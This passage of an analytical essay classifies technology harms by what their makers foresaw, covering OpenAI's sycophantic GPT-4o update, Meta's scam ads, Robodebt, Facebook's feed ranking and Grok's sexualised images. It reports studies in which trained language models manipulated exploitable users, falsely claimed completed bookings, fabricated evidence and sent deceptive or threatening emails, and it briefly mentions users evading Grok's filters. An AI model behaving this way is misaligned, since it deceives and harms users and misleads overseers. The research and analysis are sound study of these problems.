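Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose the most. It nearly tripled, adding about 31,000 false posts per million, while the model won 57.5% of its contests against its untrained version.

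Models that became more successful did not always become less honest. Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them. El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was, because its election figures pair one model's gain in votes with the other's increase in disinformation. They also tested the trained Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So, at least for sales, the gain in persuasion was not just an artefact of the simulated customers.

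An average can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some gave it a better rating if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice, even when only 2% of users were exploitable. At that rate, a trial with 100 randomly chosen users would include two exploitable users on average and have a 13% chance of including none.

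After this training, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved its test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. In another setting, the model claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that a second model considered harmful, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of travelling. The researchers simulated all the users, including the exploitable ones, so a company can't use the experiment to estimate how many of its own users are exploitable.

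Later work found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical London trials and rewarded them for making another model, the juror, more confident of guilt. The prosecutors had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count fabricated claims. When the juror started out doubtful, training raised the number from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument also helped persuade the juror, but the reward did not favour honest methods. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, which suggests that some were errors rather than lies. Combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty.

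Models may behave dishonestly without extra training. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 advanced models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year at a time. The models were instructed to run their businesses profitably and were given no guidance on honesty. Of the 2,583 emails they sent to one another, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat, and false claims were the most common. Models that earned more were no more or less likely to send such emails, but the odds were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. Li and colleagues do not claim to show causes, and the study had no comparison group with a different goal, so it is unclear how much of the dishonesty came from the instruction to make a profit.

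### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the update praised almost any idea and supported even delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI said the update had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

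OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, rating these with several reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

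For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style,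 and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when other test results are good.

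Researchers disagree about how much users' ratings contribute to sycophancy in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences, increases sycophancy if flattering answers make up an unusually large share of the highest-scoring answers. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned to follow instructions from example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

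These findings are compatible, because the theorem's condition may hold for some models and not for others. They do not refute OpenAI's explanation, since Yang and colleagues did not test a signal from live users' ratings. But they make it harder for developers in general to blame the public's taste for flattery, because developers choose the example answers.

By OpenAI's account, the update belongs under Type 3, because the company knew that ChatGPT had an enormous effect and thought it was improving the product. The update arguably fits Type 2 if it is classified separately from ChatGPT as a whole, because OpenAI expected it to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Type 4 would require evidence that someone expected substantial harm, and the testers' vague unease falls short of that. However, the only detailed evidence of what people at OpenAI believed comes from OpenAI.

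It is also uncertain whether the update did harm on a societal scale, and there is no good evidence that it did. It was available for about four days on a service with 500 million weekly users. If 2% of them had been as easy to exploit as the people in Williams and colleagues' simulation, that would have been 10 million people, but nobody knows the real share. OpenAI did not publish how many people the update harmed. Other cases of harm linked to sycophancy have led to lawsuits against the company, but they do not measure the effect of this update.

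## Harm accepted as a side effect of another goal

A harm is an accepted side effect (Type 4) when the people who cause it believe beforehand that it is certain or substantially likely, and let it happen for the sake of something else, such as profit, influence or savings. They must not be aiming at the harm, and they must be able to prevent or reduce it. The GPT-4o update would have been a Type 4 harm if someone at OpenAI with the power to stop it had expected substantial damage and released it anyway.

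One way to check whether makers aimed at a harm is to ask whether they would still have got what they wanted if it had not occurred. A delivery firm whose vans wake a street at five every morning would be just as well off if everyone slept through the noise, so the lost sleep is a side effect. A firm that jams a rival's website gains nothing unless the rival's customers are shut out, so shutting them out is a means to its goal.

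### What blocks reform at X-corp

In Critch and Russell's story "Harmful A/B Testing", a company called X-corp runs automated experiments on its product. An A/B test shows different versions to different groups of users, and the company keeps whichever does better on a chosen measure, which for X-corp is growth. Its software finds that the company gains users fastest when existing users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve.

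One of the worried employees gets an outside non-profit to audit X-corp. The auditors cannot work out what the testing system is doing. No law requires X-corp to make the system understandable, and opponents of the audit argue that nobody could anyway. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp keeps growing.

X-corp keeps putting off change because of profit, and just as much because it has no legal duty to change. As long as nobody can prove harm and nobody has to disprove it, X-corp benefits from not understanding its own software. Critch and Russell want regulators to treat such companies like makers of food and medicine, and to keep examining their effect on the public. They also want AI systems that people can interpret, so that indifferent makers have fewer chances to ignore harm.

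### A rule for makers who count only their own costs

Suppose a company cares only about profit. Let G be what it gains by continuing a harmful practice, F the penalty it might face, and p the probability of having to pay. It will continue as long as G > pF. If the practice earns $50 million and there is a 10% chance of a $200 million fine, the expected penalty is $20 million, so the company continues. It would stop if the chance of a fine rose above 25%.

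The harm to other people, H, does not appear in the rule. The company makes the same decision whether the public loses $30 million or $3 billion, unless the larger loss also makes a fine more likely or larger. In this fairly precise sense, a maker is indifferent to a harm if doubling it, without changing the expected penalty, would not change what the maker does. This can be true even if its staff are kind people who feel bad about the victims.

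F should include lost business as well as fines, because customers may leave and advertisers may spend their money elsewhere. So even a selfish company has a reason to protect people who can retaliate.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints that story and later ones in the series. Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads earned the company about $7 billion a year.

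Advertisers on Meta's platforms bid against each other in automated auctions. Before an auction, software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimate reached 95%. If the estimate was lower but still suspiciously high, Meta charged the advertiser more to win the auction and called this a "penalty bid". Other software matched ads to people's interests, so people who clicked on one scam were likely to be shown more.

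Meta's 95% bar for banning an advertiser makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. Let q be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, s the harm from leaving a fraudster in place, and w the harm from banning an honest business. Banning is worthwhile when qs > (1 − q)w, and at q = 0.95 the two sides are equal if w = 19s. That ratio could be right for Meta's revenue, but it is hard to believe for the public's losses. Meta also had milder options than a ban, such as checking the advertiser's identity before running any more ads.

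The reported figures fit the decision rule. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. Even if it was certain to pay the full amount every year, G would be seven times pF. In November 2024, staff made a similar comparison, writing that the scam ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. According to the same document, the company's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take measures costing more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million.

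The public probably lost more than Meta gained. Fraudsters would not spend $7 billion on advertising unless they expected to take more than that from their victims. This argument is rough, because some of the suspicious advertisers will have been honest and some fraudsters will have misjudged their market. Still, a company that counted the public's losses as well as its own would probably have stopped most of these ads.

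The victims' losses are less clearly a side effect than the noise of the delivery vans. Meta gets paid whether or not a particular user falls for a scam, but fraudsters would soon stop advertising if nobody did. Still, Meta would have taken the same money from honest businesses just as readily, so it seems fair to put Meta under Type 4 and the fraudsters under Type 5. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes the more serious allegation that Meta knowingly used its data to help advertisers target the people most likely to respond to scams. If that is true, Meta took part in the fraud as well as tolerating it.

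### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he would not give a corrected figure. He said Meta had made the estimate to plan its spending against fraud. He denied that the company acted only when forced to and said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that tests of penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, so the higher prices did not bring in more money.

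Some of the documents support him. Managers congratulated staff who reduced scams, and Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. These targets suggest that Meta had some concern about the problem, but even meeting them would mean accepting a great deal of harm.

Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta also said its users and legitimate advertisers do not want scams and neither does the company. That would make F in the rule larger than the fines alone. The claim is plausible, and it may explain whom Meta protected first. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, partly because these scams could upset advertisers and public figures. A pensioner who loses her savings to an unknown firm has much less influence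 on Meta's revenue.

The number of scam ads a platform removes doesn't establish how well it polices them. A high count can result from good policing or from a lot of fraud, and no platform publishes how common scams are on it. Platformer takes removal counts as some evidence that Meta does worse than Google, because Meta removed 134 million pieces of scam content in part of 2025, while Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024.

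### What happened when the penalty changed

Taiwan is a better test because its regulators raised the penalty sharply. They told Meta to verify the identity of all its advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff put its revenue from rule-breaking ads in Taiwan at about $342 million a year, so fines on 1,900 ads would have equaled that revenue. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profit there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry later reported that investment scam ads had fallen by 96%. Verification may not explain the whole drop, since the government also built a system for scanning ads and a website for reporting them. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%.

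When an advertiser could no longer reach people in Taiwan, Meta's software showed the same ads more often in other countries. Staff noted that this moved the revenue and some of the harm to those countries. One country can therefore change the company's decision about that country's citizens and leave people elsewhere slightly worse off.

Meta could have verified advertisers everywhere. Its staff estimated that this would take less than six weeks in any given country, cost about $2 billion and lose up to 4.8% of total revenue, or another $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. Much of the lost revenue would have come from fraudsters, and their victims should hardly be expected to accept harm so that Meta can keep it. Losing honest advertisers who could not or would not verify themselves would be a real cost, but the reported figures do not separate their revenue from the fraudsters'.

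Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers is harder to interpret. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese ad revenue that came from banned content from 19% to 9%, much more than the rule would predict from the threat of fines alone. Meta then disbanded the team after what one document called a "follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. When one employee later asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies behind many of the banned ads, a colleague answered that the effect on revenue was too high.

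Governments have since tried to penalise companies for accepting such harms. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) reports that scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of views in the EU. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), Meta had itself listed scam ads as a risk in four annual reports, and the Commission thought the risk had barely changed over that time. The reports are strong evidence that Meta foresaw the harm, whatever one thinks of its efforts to prevent it. Meta rejects the findings, which are not final. Its spokesman said it took down over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before any user complained.

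The EU can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. If a fifth of the $7 billion came from the EU, which is only a guess, G would be $1.4 billion there. A 14% chance of the maximum fine would then be enough to make stopping worthwhile.

In the United States, Santa Clara County sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that scams on its platforms cost Californians over $2.5 billion in 2024 alone (CBS News, *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California*). Rhode Island also sued in October. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, mention that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion the day before, in a data privacy case. If courts imposed a similar penalty for scam ads, the $1 billion estimate would look very low. But Price (2026), in *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads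 Again*, reports that a California judge dismissed an investment-scam suit in August, giving the plaintiffs one more chance to amend it.

### Robodebt

Governments can accept harm too, usually to save money. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple automation, without machine learning. The scheme belongs here because Critch and Russell intend their tree for algorithms in general, and its questions are about what people expected rather than how the software worked.

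A computer compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had reported while on benefits. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and truthfully report no income while on benefits for the other half. The system spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, and so counts A$13,000 as undeclared income from her time on benefits. She then has to disprove this, perhaps with payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

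The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 still indicated that no new law was needed. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because the promised savings depended on averaging. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the government draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the government kept averaging incomes for more than a year.

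When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

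Nobody fined the department, so F was mainly the risk of losing in court and having to repay the money. The department kept p low by not appealing when tribunal members ruled against averaging in 2017, which avoided a public ruling that would have applied to everyone. It was also wrong about G. The commission calculated that the scheme cost the government over A$500 million more than it saved.

The officials did not all know the same things. Someone who had read the legal advice and understood the arithmetic could foresee false debts on a large scale, while a minister who had been told everything was in order might not. The false debts were also not purely a side effect, because some of the expected savings was money that people did not owe. An official who believed that nearly all the debts were genuine could still say that he never aimed at false ones, but this would be harder for an official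 who knew otherwise.

### What separates indifference from a justified trade-off

Almost every useful technology does harm that its makers foresee. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and the health ministry in the earlier example knew that its triage system would misjudge some patients. Accepting a foreseen harm isn't enough to show indifference, because then anyone who runs an ambulance service would be indifferent. Three questions help to identify the cases that do involve indifference.

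| Case | Did the makers weigh the harm to others? | Did they take precautions that were worth the cost? | Did the people at risk have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A triage system that parliament approved after a published trial | Yes | Yes, if nurses review doubtful cases | Partly, through parliament and a right to a second opinion |
| X-corp's product tests | No, it never measured the harm | No | No |
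| Scam ads at Meta | Reported documents mostly compare revenue with fines | Some, within a limit on lost revenue | No |
| Robodebt | No, the proposal to Cabinet obscured the legal problem | No, the system treated an average as proof of debt | Very little, since people had to disprove the debts |

Weighing the harm is necessary, but the calculation has to count the victims' losses at roughly their real size. Meta's staff calculated carefully, and so would any company that followed G > pF, but that isn't enough if those losses are left out or undercounted. An organisation can also make a harm look acceptable by comparing a technology with having nothing at all. Suppose that 300 patients a year would die in the queue without the triage system, and that 40 die with it because of misjudgements. The ministry can say that the system saves 260 lives. But if nurses could cheaply check the doubtful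 cases and prevent 25 of those 40 deaths, saving 260 lives doesn't excuse the ministry for allowing those 25.

Precautions should therefore be judged separately. A precaution is worth taking if the total burden it places on everyone is smaller than the harm it prevents. Losing profits that come from the harm itself doesn't count as a burden. Robodebt officials could have used averages to choose whom to investigate, then asked employers for payslips before demanding money. This would have required more staff and recovered less money, but much of the difference would have been money that nobody owed.

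Giving people a say is the hardest standard to apply. A government cannot ask each of ten million people to consent to a new technology, and if everyone had a veto, a single objection could block a hospital. A majority vote is not enough, because the majority may put the burden on a minority, such as people on benefits. A reasonable compromise is to require approval from someone who answers to the people at risk, and to let anyone who is harmed challenge the decision and receive compensation. Even this can fail in an emergency, when a ministry may be right to act before anyone has voted.

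A maker can meet one of these standards and fail another, and the standards do not produce a score. They are most useful as evidence of whether a larger harm would have changed the decision. A ministry that has measured the deaths, paid for nurses and promised to stop if deaths pass a stated number has shown in advance that more deaths would change its decision. X-corp does not know how much harm it is doing, which shows that a larger harm would not have changed its decision.

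### AI companies that warn about their own work

In 2023, leading AI scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These companies kept building more powerful systems. Nobody supposes that the executives want a catastrophe, but if they think their own systems pose a substantial risk, they fall under Type 4 of the tree, along with X-corp.

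The statement alone does not quite establish this, because it gives no probability and does not say whose AI would be responsible. An executive could sign it because he fears his competitors' systems and believes that his own will make the world safer. Any harm from his own systems would then be Type 3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to discussing harm from his own company's AI in November 2025, when he wrote about what governments do when things go "catastrophically wrong". Platformer reports that his example was an AI, possibly one of OpenAI's, coordinating a cyberattack that disrupts critical infrastructure.

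One objection to the term "willful indifference" is that it poorly describes AI developers who warn the public, employ safety researchers and ask for regulation, since indifferent people do not usually do these things. Some of these developers sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases and end poverty, and that these benefits justify the risk, or that rivals would build the same systems anyway. Using the same term for them and for a company that never checked whether it was hurting its users seems to obscure a difference between the two.

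This type of harm is defined by the decision to accept it, and worrying about a risk does not make it smaller for the people exposed to it. If someone thinks a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million. Very few people would accept that person's worry as an excuse for imposing the risk on them. Someone who warned about the harm beforehand also cannot claim to have been surprised by it.

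Both sides have a point, and they disagree mainly about what to call the harm. Calling it an accepted side effect avoids that dispute. Whether a company is also indifferent depends on whether it adjusts its behaviour to the size of the danger. A company that delays a product when its estimate of the risk rises is not indifferent in this sense, but one that publishes a higher estimate and keeps to the same schedule may be, even if it employs many safety researchers.

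The three standards give mixed results. The companies have weighed the danger, at least in public, though their estimates are guesses and they have a large financial stake in the answer. The quality of their precautions varies. Most of the people at risk have had no say. Signing a public statement that asks governments to prioritize the problem invites them to intervene, but it does not give the companies permission to continue in the meantime.

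Penalties are also a poor restraint because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $20 trillion of damage, it can lose at most $1 trillion, and other people bear the rest. After an extinction, nobody would be left to collect a fine. Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that the federal government is in effect the insurer of last resort once something gets big enough. He later said that he had been talking about catastrophes and that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. However, a company's own losses make up the smallest share of the total in a catastrophe.

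Another problem with using the tree to judge these companies is that it classifies them by what they expect, which outsiders learn largely from what the companies choose to publish. A company that studies the danger and announces it may end up under Type 4, while a rival with the same product avoids studying it and remains under Type 3. If Type 4 carries more blame, a selfish company has an incentive to stop studying the danger. Also considering what the makers had good reason to expect, as X-corp's case already required, would put both companies in the same type.

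## When an unexpected harm becomes an accepted one

A product can do worse-than-expected harm one year and accepted harm the next, without any change to its software, because its makers have learned more about its effects. Critch and Russell's tree classifies harms by what the makers expect, but doesn't specify when. Classifying a harm that goes on for years therefore requires finding the date when the makers' expectations changed.

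### What the makers knew, and when

Makers usually learn about a harm in stages, and each stage leaves its own evidence.

| Stage | What the makers have | Evidence that dates it |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | A reason to look into the matter | A complaint, an odd survey result, a worried message |
| Internal confirmation | Good grounds to think substantial harm likely | A test or report, and proof that it reached someone who could act on it |
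| Available remedy | A way to reduce the harm at a roughly known cost | Trial results, or the same fix already working elsewhere |
| Decision | A choice to fix the problem, wait or carry on | Minutes, launch records, budgets |

An unexpected harm becomes an accepted one when the AI's makers have confirmation of the harm and a remedy for it, and have had a reasonable time to act. A manager's decision to turn down a fix is often the best evidence of when this happened, because the manager must have known about both the problem and the fix, but the decision doesn't itself set the date. Companies seldom write down a decision to do nothing, so an investigator may have to infer one from the months that passed without action.

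Makers can always withdraw a product, so in one sense a remedy always exists. The less damage a withdrawal would do, the less time they can reasonably spend looking for a better remedy. Withdrawing a hospital's triage system might kill patients, whereas withdrawing a photo editor would only annoy people.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update a few days after launching it. Facebook took about two years to reach a recorded decision after the first warning signs about its news feed.

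### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's personalised news feed would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to people, and he expected users to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. Metz, who saw some of the documents, reported for CNN Business that the company devised the plan quickly that December.

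Facebook planned to rank posts by how much "meaningful social interaction" they were likely to produce. It measured success with a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Before multipliers, a holiday photo that 300 people liked would score 300 points, while a post that provoked 11 people into writing long insults would score 330.

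In the summer of 2018, within months of the change, Facebook surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed to complain that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. But tests in August showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

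By April 2019 the evidence was much stronger. Two Facebook researchers reported that the share of negative posts from one Polish party's social media team had risen from half to 80%, and that the team blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. The researchers had not run an experiment, and politicians have their own reasons to blame Facebook. But parties in several countries were admitting something unflattering about themselves, which makes their account more credible than a publisher's complaint about lost traffic.

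The same month, a data scientist proposed a fix that would limit how far posts spread beyond the original author's friends and followers. His colleagues later focused on the part of the algorithm that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

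Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending it to other subjects. In April 2020 she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that ranked political content with less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share it.

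On this evidence, the harm was worse than expected until about April 2019. Over the next year, Facebook's staff developed and tested a fix, as a careful company would, although Facebook could also have restored the old ranking in the meantime. From April 2020, Zuckerberg seems to have accepted, for the sake of engagement, whatever harm applying the fix more widely would have prevented. That was only part of the harm, because Facebook had already applied the fix to civic and health content and was making similar changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

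Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. This is a reasonable defence of the original mistake, but a weaker one of the decision in 2020, when that team had found a problem and brought Zuckerberg a solution. Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. A ranking change could still make an old division worse, but the documents don't establish by how much. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the feed changed, so only experiments on feeds could separate the effect of the ranking change from that of the existing conflict.

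### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly posts its answers from its own account on the social network X, which is run by xAI's sister company X Corp. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit images on X, including other people's. Within days, users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

The companies said that they became aware of the problem and began investigating on 28 December, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok's account apologised the same day for an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. The companies' statement is much better evidence of what they knew than the apology, which is poor evidence because a chatbot wrote it. Grok's messages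 can be unreliable, according to Ashley St. Clair, who is suing over explicit images of herself. She said in an interview quoted by PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that Grok had promised to stop making them and then made more.

Most of the images came after that date. On 31 December Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

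The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children between 29 December and 8 January. It looked at a random sample of 20,000 images and found that about 65% were sexualised, including 101 of children. Scaling that up to all 4.6 million images from those 11 days gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Because the sample contained only 101, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. The group counted people in swimwear, so its total includes some fairly mild pictures, but neither estimate covers images that people made privately in Grok's own app. When the Canadian commissioner asked xAI how many harmful images the app had produced, the company answered that it had no reliable way to tell.

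On 8 January X limited making images with Grok's account to paying users. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that others could still edit images and undress people. A week later X said nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced leotards, and that people could still make sexual images in the app and on the website.

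X and xAI say that "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss". That is a fair explanation of why a filter failed, but not of why the companies left the feature on for another 11 days while the images appeared in public. They could have stopped Grok's account from posting any images of people while they worked on the filter. A few days of confusion over the holidays would be understandable, but by early January the images look like an accepted side effect, even if nobody at either company knew anything before 28 December.

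There is evidence that people knew earlier. According to Lawfare, the first explicit images of people without their consent appeared in August 2024, when Grok gained its image features. In June 2025 a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. For *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of the two companies. Two people told them that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress people since the spring of 2025. These sources are mostly anonymous and the warnings have no exact dates, but if the sources are right, the harm went from unexpected to accepted months before the new button appeared.

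Some of the harm may have been more than a side effect. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days in December. If xAI wanted those users and knew that many came to undress people in images, the images were closer to a means of attracting them than a side effect. But we can't tell from the download figures why people came.

Regulators have been slow to settle any of this. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found in June 2026 that the companies had no valid consent to use people's pictures in this way and had not done enough in response. The companies disagreed and argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate. Dufresne replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it commercially. He recommended suspending the image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. According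 to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, xAI refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits, and Dufresne could not compel it to do more.

In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, describes a still-open inquiry with no provisional finding. The European Commission was also still investigating in early December. The Canadian findings concern consent and safeguards, so they do not establish when either company's managers first knew.

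### Reasons not to look

If people blame makers more for harms they knew about, makers may prefer deliberate ignorance. A maker is deliberately ignorant when it suspects a harm, has a practical way to check, and chooses not to because the answer might be inconvenient. Deliberate ignorance is hard to prove because a busy or careless company also leaves things unchecked.

X may have been careless about Grok's risks, or it may have preferred not to know about them. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. According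 to Mondaq, the privacy assessment of Grok's improved image tool was not complete until March 2026, eight months after the launch. These gaps show that the companies did not look properly. Showing that they preferred not to know would require further evidence, such as a message from a manager telling staff to leave Grok out.

The best-known allegation of this kind is against Meta, which US school districts are suing, along with other social media companies, over harm to young people. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a filing by the districts' lawyers that quotes internal documents about Project Mercury, a 2020 study of people who stopped using Facebook. After a week without it, they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. The lawyers allege that Meta then called off the research and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media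 narrative" about the company, even though some staff thought it was valid. They also allege that Meta told Congress it had no way to measure whether its products harmed teenage girls.

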